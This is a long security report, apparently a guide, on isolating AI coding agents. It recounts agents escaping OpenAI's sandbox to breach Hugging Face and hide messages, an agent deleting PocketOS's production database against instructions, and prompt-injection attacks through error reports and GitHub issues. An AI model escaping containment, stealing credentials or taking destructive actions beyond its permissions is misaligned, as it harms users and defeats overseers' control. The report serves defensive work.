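Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure by using credentials that its users had exposed online and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, which process datasets, and took full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026),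 published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended. The alert was for unusual use of the mirror's accounts inside OpenAI, and nobody yet knew it was connected to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. They also used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from the mirror's container and take over its host machine.

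On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped the companies see that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders also disabled 311 sections of the mirror that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### What OpenAI changed

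OpenAI removed the package service from its container environment and required every run there to use a microVM. It then began building stricter protections across all its research systems.

| What had failed | OpenAI's change |
|---|---|
| Containers and their host machines | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network limits that agents could get around | Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster |
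| Internet access through shared services | No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk runs, which may use only a cached service for specific tasks |
| Weak supporting services | Isolation, restriction or replacement of any that remain |
| Slow responses to warnings | A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

The two network layers have to be independent because agents can change a layer once they control the system that enforces it. On July 19, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network, which could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has added controls to prevent runs and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new routes.

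The cached service still needs care, because in May agents used an earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face. That cache was forwarding requests that changed outside websites as well as requests to download from them. A safer cache would give high-risk runs only stored copies and accept nothing from them that another run could read.

These changes were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. It also says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Few companies running coding agents would need to spend that much. Removing a shared credential or limiting a mirror's internet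 access costs far less.

### Bad configuration or more capable models

In *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of Coder argues that the incident would have had a very different outcome if OpenAI had configured its sandbox properly. He uses a public scoring system that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). OpenAI's network boundary gets a 2 because software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it. Coder sells development environments, so its chief executive has an interest in persuading readers that sandboxes differ in quality.

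The piece relied on early disclosures, in which OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" but didn't explain how it separated code from the host. The technical report later gave stronger evidence of bad configuration, including the shared credential, the unpatched kernel and the warnings that staff didn't act on.

Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to the mirror. They could have asked a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location, which would have closed the main route. According to the technical report, alerts in June and July reached staff, who underestimated the problem, so Keirstead was wrong to suspect that nobody was monitoring the environment.

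OpenAI gives more weight to the models' abilities, arguing that they are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several systems if safeguards are insufficient. This explanation makes OpenAI look less careless, so it needs supporting evidence. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product, and when OpenAI blocked one route, they soon found another. An operator can't prevent that just by applying every available update.

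OpenAI's set-up was also fairly normal. The mirror served the same purpose as the rules that researchers wrote for ExploitGym, the hacking test in this incident. Those rules allowed package installation and a few necessary tools but blocked other outside connections (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). AISI similarly says that its decision to allow open internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

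The two readings are compatible. A mirror with no internet connection would have blocked the route that agents used on July 8, however capable they were. Less capable models probably wouldn't have found the flaws, so the same configuration might have kept working for years. Stronger sandboxes alone would not have been enough. OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had argued for microVMs over containers and gVisor in a talk on July 1, but a microVM doesn't protect a mirror that the code inside is allowed to contact.

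Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, offers another explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Martin notes that OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. This only partly fits OpenAI, which had alerts but didn't stop the runs. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

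Ordinary coding agents are less likely to behave this way. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also ran code on one of Hugging Face's workers during the incident, with its usual safeguards reduced. An operator should therefore reconsider what its runs share whenever it adopts a more capable model, even if nothing else has changed.

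## Developers' own machines

A developer's laptop usually has one user, so code that an agent runs there puts few other users at risk. The danger comes from the logins that developers collect over the years, most of which an agent started from a terminal can use. Sandboxes are still uncommon on laptops. In the survey behind *SideKernel*, 26 of the 68 people who used coding agents were running them in an isolated environment, and 35 had never done so, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the agent users worked in security, so the share of developers in general who isolate their agents is probably lower.

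### What a working laptop holds

These are the main items on a typical work laptop, with a way to reduce the damage from each.

| Item | What code can do with it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | Sign in to servers and push to repositories | A key on a physical device that needs a touch for each use |
| Cloud keys | Read, change or delete whatever the developer can | Short sessions, with read-only access by default |
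| Package-registry tokens | Publish a malicious version of the company's software | No token on the laptop, and publishing only from CI |
| Browser sessions | Act as the developer on any site that is logged in | A separate account or machine for the agent |
| Environment files | Open the databases and services they name | Passwords for test systems only |
| Company network connection | Contact internal systems that have no public address | Connecting only when the work needs it |

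Browser sessions and the company network are easy to overlook. After a login, a website gives the browser a token, and anyone who copies it can often continue the session without the password or second factor. Once the developer connects to the company's VPN (an encrypted link to its internal network), other programs on the laptop can usually use the connection too, including a test that an agent wrote.

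In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains that an agent has the permissions of the developer who starts it unless a sandbox restricts it. The same applies to `pytest` in the earlier example.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. The founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the service. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

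Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the volume's backups as well. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent that Saturday helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

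Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so each one effectively gave administrator access. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens are limited to particular projects and environments. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that allow domain changes but forbid deletions, so a token limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the database.

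When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the agent's instructions did prohibit destructive actions, and it went ahead anyway. Keeping the token off the laptop or blocking connections to Railway's API would have prevented the deletion.

An agent can also destroy local work without any credential. In the Windows case, a cleanup followed junctions into a developer's live files and also deleted the stored contents of the project's Git history. TechRadar reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the files. The account comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. The simplest protection is a copy on another machine, where the agent has no permission to delete it.

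### Packages that steal a developer's logins

A malicious package has the same access to a developer's machine whether a person or an agent installs it. On November 24, 2025, an engineer at Trigger.dev, a developer tools company, installed packages for an experiment. One of them searched the laptop for credentials and sent what it found to an attacker. About two hours later, the attacker used the engineer's GitHub access to start copying the company's repositories, and made 669 copies.

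The next afternoon, the attacker overwrote 199 branches in 16 repositories and closed 42 pull requests within ten minutes. Colleagues noticed the flood of notifications and removed the engineer's account about four minutes later. They restored every branch within seven hours from GitHub's record of recent pushes, public copies of the repositories and old versions on their own machines, but they could not take back the private code.

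The damage stopped there partly because the malware couldn't spread to customers through Trigger.dev's packages. The laptop held no token for publishing them, and publishing needed a second factor anyway. But the engineer later found a private key in the laptop's trash folder. It belonged to the company's GitHub app, which could read and change customers' repositories. To use the key, the attacker would also have needed each customer's installation number, which was in a database that the attacker hadn't reached. Trigger.dev replaced the key within 90 minutes of finding it and found no sign of misuse, but couldn't completely rule it out.

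Even a company with a large security team can lose credentials this way. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 reached two employees' devices. The malware stole a limited set of credentials from source repositories that the employees could open. Those repositories also held the certificates that identify an app as OpenAI's, so the company replaced the certificates. Mac users had to update their apps by June 12 as a result. OpenAI was already introducing a minimum age for new packages, which would have blocked the download, but the setting hadn't reached those two devices.

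Malware can also use an agent that is already on the laptop. In August 2025, a malicious version of the build tool Nx looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. According to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, it started the agents it found with their permission prompts turned off and told them to search for keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the developer's GitHub login to publish the results, and the attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories, and developers had to replace their keys at every service involved. Any program with the developer's rights can start a logged-in agent, so a list of what code on the laptop can reach should include the agent.

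Installing the tools for a sandbox can expose a developer's machine to malicious code. Tensorlake runs agents' code in isolated environments, and developers connect to it through an npm package they install on their own machines. On October 8, 2026, researchers found a malicious version of the package about 11 minutes after its release. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malicious version ran during installation, outside Tensorlake's sandbox, and searched for npm and GitHub tokens, browser profiles and AI tool settings.

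In some circumstances, the same malware could wipe the developer's home directory if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. People who suspect an infection should therefore switch the laptop off before revoking the tokens from another machine. They should also check for open sessions, because replacing a stored key doesn't always end a session a thief has already started. Trigger.dev couldn't revoke the engineer's Amazon cloud sessions and had to block them with a separate rule, about an hour after it removed the GitHub account.

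### Planted error reports

An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can run commands on the laptop without getting a malicious package onto it. In 2026 Tenet Security tested this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers report errors, so anyone can submit a false report. When a developer asked an agent to fix the latest errors, the agent read the planted report, treated its contents as Sentry's own advice and ran the commands in it with the developer's full permissions.

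Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed that it worked against more than 100 real targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with usable keys exposed. The attack worked even when the agents were instructed to ignore untrusted data.

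Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from publishing a high rate. The rate also doesn't separate agents with a working sandbox from those without one, and a sandbox with no network access would have limited what the commands could steal. The weakness is still real, because an agent that fixes bugs has to read bug reports, and strangers can write them.

### Why approval prompts wear out

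Coding agents first dealt with these risks by asking permission. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but asked before writing a file, running a command or using the network. This seemed reasonable because most users were developers who could judge a command. But Anthropic saw approval fatigue within weeks, and its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless and a fully attentive user would also approve most of them. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic, which observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The time involved helps explain why. If an agent asks 100 times a day and a careful reading takes 20 seconds, the developer would spend about 33 minutes a day on prompts, nearly all of them for commands like running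 a test or listing a folder.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. A user who is watching can catch an agent that has misunderstood the task and is rewriting the wrong module. Watching wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

Approval prompts also depend on the user knowing what the agent should be doing. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee believed the attacker's prompt was routine. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, because the request came from the user.

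These problems are a reason to use fewer prompts, but prompts are still useful for rare actions with serious consequences. Someone who sees two prompts a week, each naming a production system, will probably read them. A sandbox makes prompts rarer because the agent can do ordinary work inside it without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce the 100 daily prompts to 16.

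NVIDIA recommends that developers approve each exception separately, because an attacker can reuse an approval that covers all later requests. It also recommends that companies block access to the most sensitive files in a way that no individual approval can override, so that a tired developer can't expose them with one click.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex always asks before it uses a connected tool that declares an action destructive. This depends on the tool's description being correct, and it wouldn't cover a case like PocketOS, where the agent sent an ordinary web request with a token from a file. The service that receives such a request is in a better position to ask for confirmation. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a reply to a text message. Railway's 48-hour delay may be more dependable, since it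 works even if nobody was paying attention at the time.

Codex can also send requests for approval to a second agent, which checks them for attempts to steal data, find credentials or do something destructive. If the reviewer times out or fails, the action doesn't run. Using a reviewer means the developer has fewer requests to check, but a reviewing model can make mistakes too, so it works best as an addition to the sandbox.

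### What the built-in sandboxes allow

Claude Code and Codex both have sandboxes that use the operating system's own rules, and their normal settings are similar.

| | Claude Code on macOS and Linux | Codex on macOS and Linux | Codex on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Almost anything the developer can read | Almost anything the developer can read | Almost anything the developer can read |
| Write | The project folder | The project and temporary folders, except some settings folders | The project folder, except some settings folders |
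| Contact | Nothing until the developer allows a domain | Nothing until the developer allows network access | Nothing until the developer allows network access |
| Enforced by | Seatbelt or bubblewrap, with a proxy outside the sandbox | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Separate local accounts, restricted permissions and Windows Firewall |

Codex uses its sandbox by default. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox for macOS and Linux in October 2025, developers had to turn it on with a command. On Windows, developers can use either agent's Linux sandbox by running the agent inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows. WSL2 normally makes the Windows drive available to Linux programs, so credentials on that drive may still be readable.

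Running Codex directly on Windows took more work because Windows had no suitable ready-made tool. Its AppContainer system suits apps whose file needs are known in advance, so it was a poor fit for a coding agent. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with stronger isolation, but Home editions of Windows don't include it, and OpenAI wanted the agent to work on the developer's real files with the developer's own tools. OpenAI could also have marked the project folder as less trusted so that Codex could write there with reduced rights, but every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written there too.

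The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex needed no administrator rights. It restricted file writes well, but it blocked network access only through settings that ordinary tools follow and hostile code could ignore. Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but it couldn't distinguish sandboxed commands from the developer's own programs while both ran under the same account. So OpenAI added two local accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setting this up needs administrator rights. Codex also has an "unelevated" mode. OpenAI used that name for the first version, so developers probably shouldn't rely on the mode's network block to stop hostile code.

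In both products, a person can let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic points out that in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox controls whether each command is sandboxed. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can therefore lead to a command running without the restrictions.

If a developer turns on network access for commands in Codex and changes nothing else, the code can contact any address directly. Limiting it to named domains requires a second setting, which is off by default.

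### Why broad read access exposes credentials

Both sandboxes let code read almost any file because programs need files from all over the computer. A test may use a compiler in one folder, shared libraries in another and Git settings in the developer's home directory. A sandbox that blocked all of these would break many projects, and developers would turn it off.

Windows normally stops one account from reading another account's profile folder, which is where most of a developer's credentials are. This would have blocked the new accounts OpenAI uses for Codex on Windows from reading the developer's profile, but ordinary tools would have failed, so the set-up program deliberately gives those accounts permission to read it.

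Suppose `pytest` runs in one of these sandboxes and a malicious library reads the developer's cloud key. With the network off, the library can't send the key out directly, but it can still leak it by slower routes. It can print the key in the test results, which the harness then sends to the model's provider. It can also hide the key in a file that the developer later pushes to a public repository, or wait until the developer approves a command that uses the network.

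Secrets can leak without an attacker. @IT describes how an agent that needs the name of a key opens the project's environment file and reads the key's value too. The value can then end up in a test, a settings file or the commit history. GitGuardian found that code written with AI help leaked secrets about twice as often as other code.

The remedy is to block reading secrets as well as sending them. NVIDIA recommends that the sandbox block reads outside the project folder, except for specific files the work needs, such as the login key for one repository. Claude Code lets developers allow or deny access to chosen paths, so they can block the folders that hold SSH and cloud keys in a few minutes. This doesn't protect an environment file inside the project folder, which should contain only passwords for test systems.

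### Files that trusted programs run later

Sandboxed code can add commands to a Git hook, which a trusted program outside the sandbox then runs. Laptops offer many other ways to do this. A terminal runs a startup file each time it opens, and editors and agents have their own hooks, which run on events such as saving a file or sending a prompt.

Suppose the failing test contains malicious code that adds a hook to the agent's settings. The sandbox permits this because the settings are in the project folder. The hook does nothing during the test, but when the developer next opens the project, the agent reads its settings and runs the hook outside the sandbox, where it can read every key on the laptop and contact any address. If the developer has committed the settings file, the hook can also reach colleagues who download the project.

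Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that made this kind of file more dangerous. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the settings of a project downloaded from someone else before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so a hook in those settings would run before the developer could answer. In all three cases, Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the answer before processing the project's settings. Research on sandbox escapes in 2026 also described confined code writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on.

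To prevent this, Codex makes three project folders read-only: `.git`, which holds Git's hooks and settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold settings for agents. As a result, the agent can't commit its work from inside the sandbox and has to ask for approval. NVIDIA says that an agent should never be able to change such files, even with approval, and that only the developer should be able to edit them, by hand.

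No list of protected files can be complete, because the agent's job includes editing some files that run commands. An agent that adds a build step has to edit the build file, and the developer then runs that file by typing `make`. The safest habit is to run the project's commands inside the sandbox too, including those a person types. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, with its extensions and the programs it starts. If that isn't practical, the developer should check changes to build files and scripts before running anything outside the sandbox.

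### A separate account

The simplest stronger option is a second account on the same laptop, without administrator rights and used only for agents. NVIDIA recommends a separate user for agents where possible. The operating system keeps accounts apart, so code running in the agent's account can't normally read the developer's private keys or use their browser sessions. This separation is worth checking, because some Linux systems let one account read ordinary files in another's home folder.

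The account costs nothing and doesn't slow the code down, but it takes some effort to use. The developer has to install or share tools, set permissions so that both accounts can edit the project, and give the agent its own logins with limited access. Files that one account creates can also have the wrong owner for the other, which causes errors that are tedious to fix.

Code run under a separate account still uses the laptop's kernel and can reach the local network, the company VPN and any program that accepts connections on the laptop. A firewall rule for the agent's account can block those connections, as OpenAI's Windows sandbox does. A separate account protects well against accidents and simple credential theft, but much less well against code that attacks the kernel.

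### A local microVM

A microVM on the laptop gives the agent its own kernel and file system. SideKernel, by Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a detailed example for Macs. A developer types one command in a project folder, and SideKernel starts a small Linux machine that contains that folder and a copy of Claude Code. The developer's other files stay outside, but the agent can request one, and the developer approves the request in a window on the Mac.

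SideKernel keeps the Claude login in the Mac's password store, and a credential proxy outside the virtual machine adds it to requests. If the developer first logs in inside the sandbox, the credential is there briefly before SideKernel moves it out. A switch cuts off all outside traffic except to Anthropic's API, and only the developer can approve turning the traffic back on. Leaving the API reachable still carries a risk, because an attacker's key for the same API was enough to take files out of Claude Cowork.

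Prasakis designed SideKernel around complaints from the 33 people in his survey who used a sandbox or had given one up. Eight had trouble with network connections between the sandbox and the laptop, eight disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. Inconvenience seems to put people off more than slowness does, though the numbers are small.

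He then compared five products on 23 tests of whether a convenience or control was built in.

| | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The totals are weak evidence about security. They count features, with equal weight for each and no allowance for how hard a feature is to use. Prasakis also built one of the products, chose the tests and ran them himself, although he fixed the pass criteria beforehand and published them. The paper contains no speed measurements, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

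Of the two leading products, SideKernel makes it easier to paste images and bring in files, while Docker Sandboxes can limit the code to chosen domains and show which ones it contacted. Docker's network controls matter more for an agent that works on private code, but they have had flaws this year, so the developer needs to keep the software up to date.

Some of SideKernel's convenience features weaken the separation between sandbox and laptop. It lets sandboxed code write to the project folder, so hostile code can damage the files there or leave commands in them to be run later. It also automatically makes any network service started in the sandbox available on the laptop, which could expose the developer to a malicious service. If the developer saves the sandbox's installed software for reuse, a malicious package can be saved with it.

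A local virtual machine also uses memory and disk space, and a Linux guest can't test a native Mac app. Anthropic ran into two other problems with Claude Cowork. The first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent outside the virtual machine but kept code execution inside it. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this isn't equivalent to live monitoring.

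### A remote workspace

A remote workspace runs the code on another computer, usually in a data center, and developers connect to it from their laptop. Claude Code's web version and Codex's cloud version work this way. The code can't read the laptop's files or browser sessions, and code that escaped the sandbox would reach the provider's machine first. Developers can also switch off the laptop while a long task runs.

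In Codex's cloud version, the environment can use the internet during set-up to install packages and can read any secrets the developer has supplied. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent's code, but a malicious package that runs during set-up could read them and send them over the internet. The developer can limit this risk by supplying only the secrets that the installation needs, such as a token that can download private packages but not publish them.

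The main drawback of a remote machine is that it can't use a phone plugged into the developer's laptop or a database running there, and it can't reach the company's internal systems unless someone opens a route, which brings back part of the risk. The developer also has to reproduce the project's set-up, pay for the computer time and trust the provider with the source code. Editing can feel slow on a poor connection, and the developer can't work offline.

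Two practices can undo the separation. Some editors forward the developer's login keys to the remote machine so that Git works there, which lets the code use those keys while the connection is open. Downloading the finished branch and running its tests on the laptop also gives the agent's code the laptop's full access again, so the tests should run in the remote workspace too.

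## CI runners

Many teams now run agents on their CI runners as well as on laptops, to review proposed changes or sort bug reports. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's agent for CI, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 that mentioned Google's. A stranger can sometimes start an agent on a CI runner and also write the text it reads, whereas on a laptop the developer at least chooses when the agent starts.

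### From trigger to result

The best-documented attacks involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI system. A repository's workflows are files that list jobs and the events that start them. When someone opens a pull request that fixes the failing test, GitHub finds the workflows that respond to pull requests, starts a runner for each job and copies in the code. The job installs packages, runs `pytest` and shows the result on the pull request's page.

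The event that triggers a job determines who can start it and what it receives. These are the usual rules for a public repository. A fork is a copy of the repository under someone else's account. The shared cache is the cache that jobs on the main branch use.

| Event | Who can cause it | Token and secrets | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the main branch | People with write access | The repository's own | Read and write |
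| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request`) | Anyone | A read-only token and no secrets | Read only; new entries go to a separate cache |
| Pull request from a fork (`pull_request_target`) | Anyone | The repository's own | Read only |
| New issue or comment | Anyone | The repository's own | Read only |
| Schedule | A timer | The repository's own | Read and write |

The event names `pull_request` and `pull_request_target` are easy to confuse. A `pull_request` job can run a stranger's code because it has access to little worth stealing. `pull_request_target` is for jobs that need the repository's own permissions, for example to run checks that use a private package registry. It becomes dangerous when such a job also downloads and runs the stranger's code, a mistake that GitHub (2026) identifies as the root cause of several supply-chain attacks.

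Since June 18, 2026, version 7 of GitHub's standard checkout step has blocked downloads of such code by default, and GitHub scheduled the same change for older supported versions in July. The change doesn't cover jobs that fetch the code with Git directly or that start from an issue comment. Workflows pinned to an exact older version keep the old behavior until someone updates them. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) recommends plain `pull_request` for any job that needs no secrets.

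GitHub creates a new repository token for each job, and the token stops working soon after the job ends. The workflow file can limit the token's permissions, for example to reading code. Secrets such as registry tokens and model-provider keys usually last much longer. Code in the job can often read both the repository token and these secrets. The checkout step normally saves the repository token to disk for later Git commands. Isbarov and colleagues recommend turning this off, a one-line change, in every repository, whether or not it uses an agent.

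A job that deploys software also needs cloud credentials. Many companies have replaced stored cloud keys with identity federation, usually through a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The job requests a signed token from GitHub that identifies the repository, workflow and branch. It sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature, compares these details with the company's rules and returns temporary credentials.

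With OIDC, the company has no permanent key to lose, but the job still holds a credential for requesting the signed token. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) that anyone with this credential can get the token and exchange it for cloud credentials. The cloud provider's rules should therefore accept only the release workflow on its branch, because a rule that accepts any job in the repository would also accept the job that runs the agent.

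Jobs pass files to later jobs through artifacts and caches. An artifact is a file that one job saves for another, such as a finished package. A cache holds files that are slow to download, such as installed libraries, so that later runs can reuse them. Until June 2026, a job that a stranger started by opening an issue could write to the shared cache, and a release job could then load what it had written. Such jobs can now only read the cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

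Some exposure remains. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that the restriction may be missing from GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. A trusted job that processes a stranger's input can still put harmful files in the cache.

### Fresh and persistent runners

A GitHub-hosted runner is a virtual machine that GitHub creates for one job and then deletes. If the job's code starts a background process or alters the compiler, the change disappears with the machine.

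Some companies run jobs on their own machines because the work needs special hardware or access to internal systems, or because it costs less. Many of these self-hosted runners persist from job to job, so jobs can be co-tenants even if they never run at the same time. Suppose a test in a stranger's pull request runs on one of these machines on Monday and replaces the program that builds packages. On Tuesday the release job uses the same machine and runs the altered program, which now has access to the publishing token.

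A self-hosted runner is usually on the company's network, so code running on it may be able to reach databases and administration pages that outside machines can't. A company that needs its own hardware can still create a new virtual machine for each job, as GNOME's administrator chose to do. It should also use separate groups of machines for untrusted pull requests and releases, and the pull request machines should have no network route to internal systems.

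Hosted runners also have a weakness, because code on them can contact any address on the internet. In March, GitHub (2026) announced plans for a firewall outside the virtual machine and aimed for a public preview within six to nine months. Until a team has such a firewall, it has to provide its own outbound traffic controls for any job that runs an agent.

### A disposable runner and a stolen publishing token

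Deleting the virtual machine after each job protects the host and the next job. It doesn't protect anything the code can use during the job, like the deploy key in the expected-loss example. If a job can publish a package, malicious code in that job can too, and deleting the machine afterwards doesn't remove the package from the computers where people have installed it.

The developers of the coding agent Cline lost a publishing token through a CI runner. On December 21, 2025, they added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue on GitHub and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow. According to *Post-mortem* by Cline's Rizwan (2026), the runner was disposable, and its repository token could only read code and edit issues.

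The workflow put each issue's title straight into Claude's instructions, so an attacker could write a title that got Claude to run a program. That program could replace libraries in the shared cache, which the nightly release job used. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that the job's three tokens were meant for test releases but would let an attacker publish to ordinary users. This was because the two extension marketplaces tie tokens to the publisher rather than to one product, and Cline used the same npm package for test and production releases.

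Khan reported the flaw on January 1, got no useful reply and published it on February 9. He had tried the prompt injection only on his own copy of the repository. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

On February 17, an attacker used the token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours and did little harm, but the attacker could have published malware just as easily. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the attack, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and stole the secrets through the issue-reading agent. That account fits the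 suspicious failures Khan had seen in Cline's nightly release job between January 31 and February 3.

Cline's publishing jobs no longer use a cache. They publish to npm through OIDC, so there is no stored npm token to steal. After replacing a credential, the team now checks that the old one no longer works, which would have caught the February mistake. GitHub's cache change would also block this route today.

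### Three demonstrations against CI agents

The other three main cases of 2026 are researchers' demonstrations. But RyotaK notes that attackers had exploited variants of the same misconfiguration before the details came out, and gives Cline as an example.

| Case | Untrusted input | Credential within reach | Outcome | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinejection (real attack) | Issue title | Publishing tokens, through the shared cache | An unauthorized npm release | Agent and publishing caches removed; OIDC for npm |
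| Comment and Control (demonstration) | Pull request titles, issues and comments | Model-provider keys and GitHub tokens | Three vendors' agents posted credentials on GitHub | Anthropic blocked one command; Google fixed its action; GitHub said it was exploring further limits |
| Flatt Security (demonstration) | Issue or pull request from an outside app | OIDC request credential, which leads to a token that can change code | A route to control of repositories, including one of Anthropic's | Version 1.0.94 of the Claude Code action |
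| Microsoft (demonstration) | Issue, pull request or comment | Anthropic API key | The agent revealed the key in a lab | Claude Code 2.1.128 |

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. In the Copilot attack, the instructions were in a hidden part of an issue, so the person who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request. GitHub had the most defenses of the three. It removed secrets from the environment of the agent's commands, scanned commits for credentials and restricted the network. But the agent's parent process still held the secrets, the scanner didn't detect them once the agent had encoded them, and the network rules had to allow connections to GitHub. The agent published four credentials in an ordinary pull request.

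Anthropic's fix for its review tool blocked the command Guan had used, but Guan points out that another common command reveals the same information. Guan recommends listing the tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. Users who keep an old version of an action don't get the fix, and *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three vendors had published an advisory to warn them.

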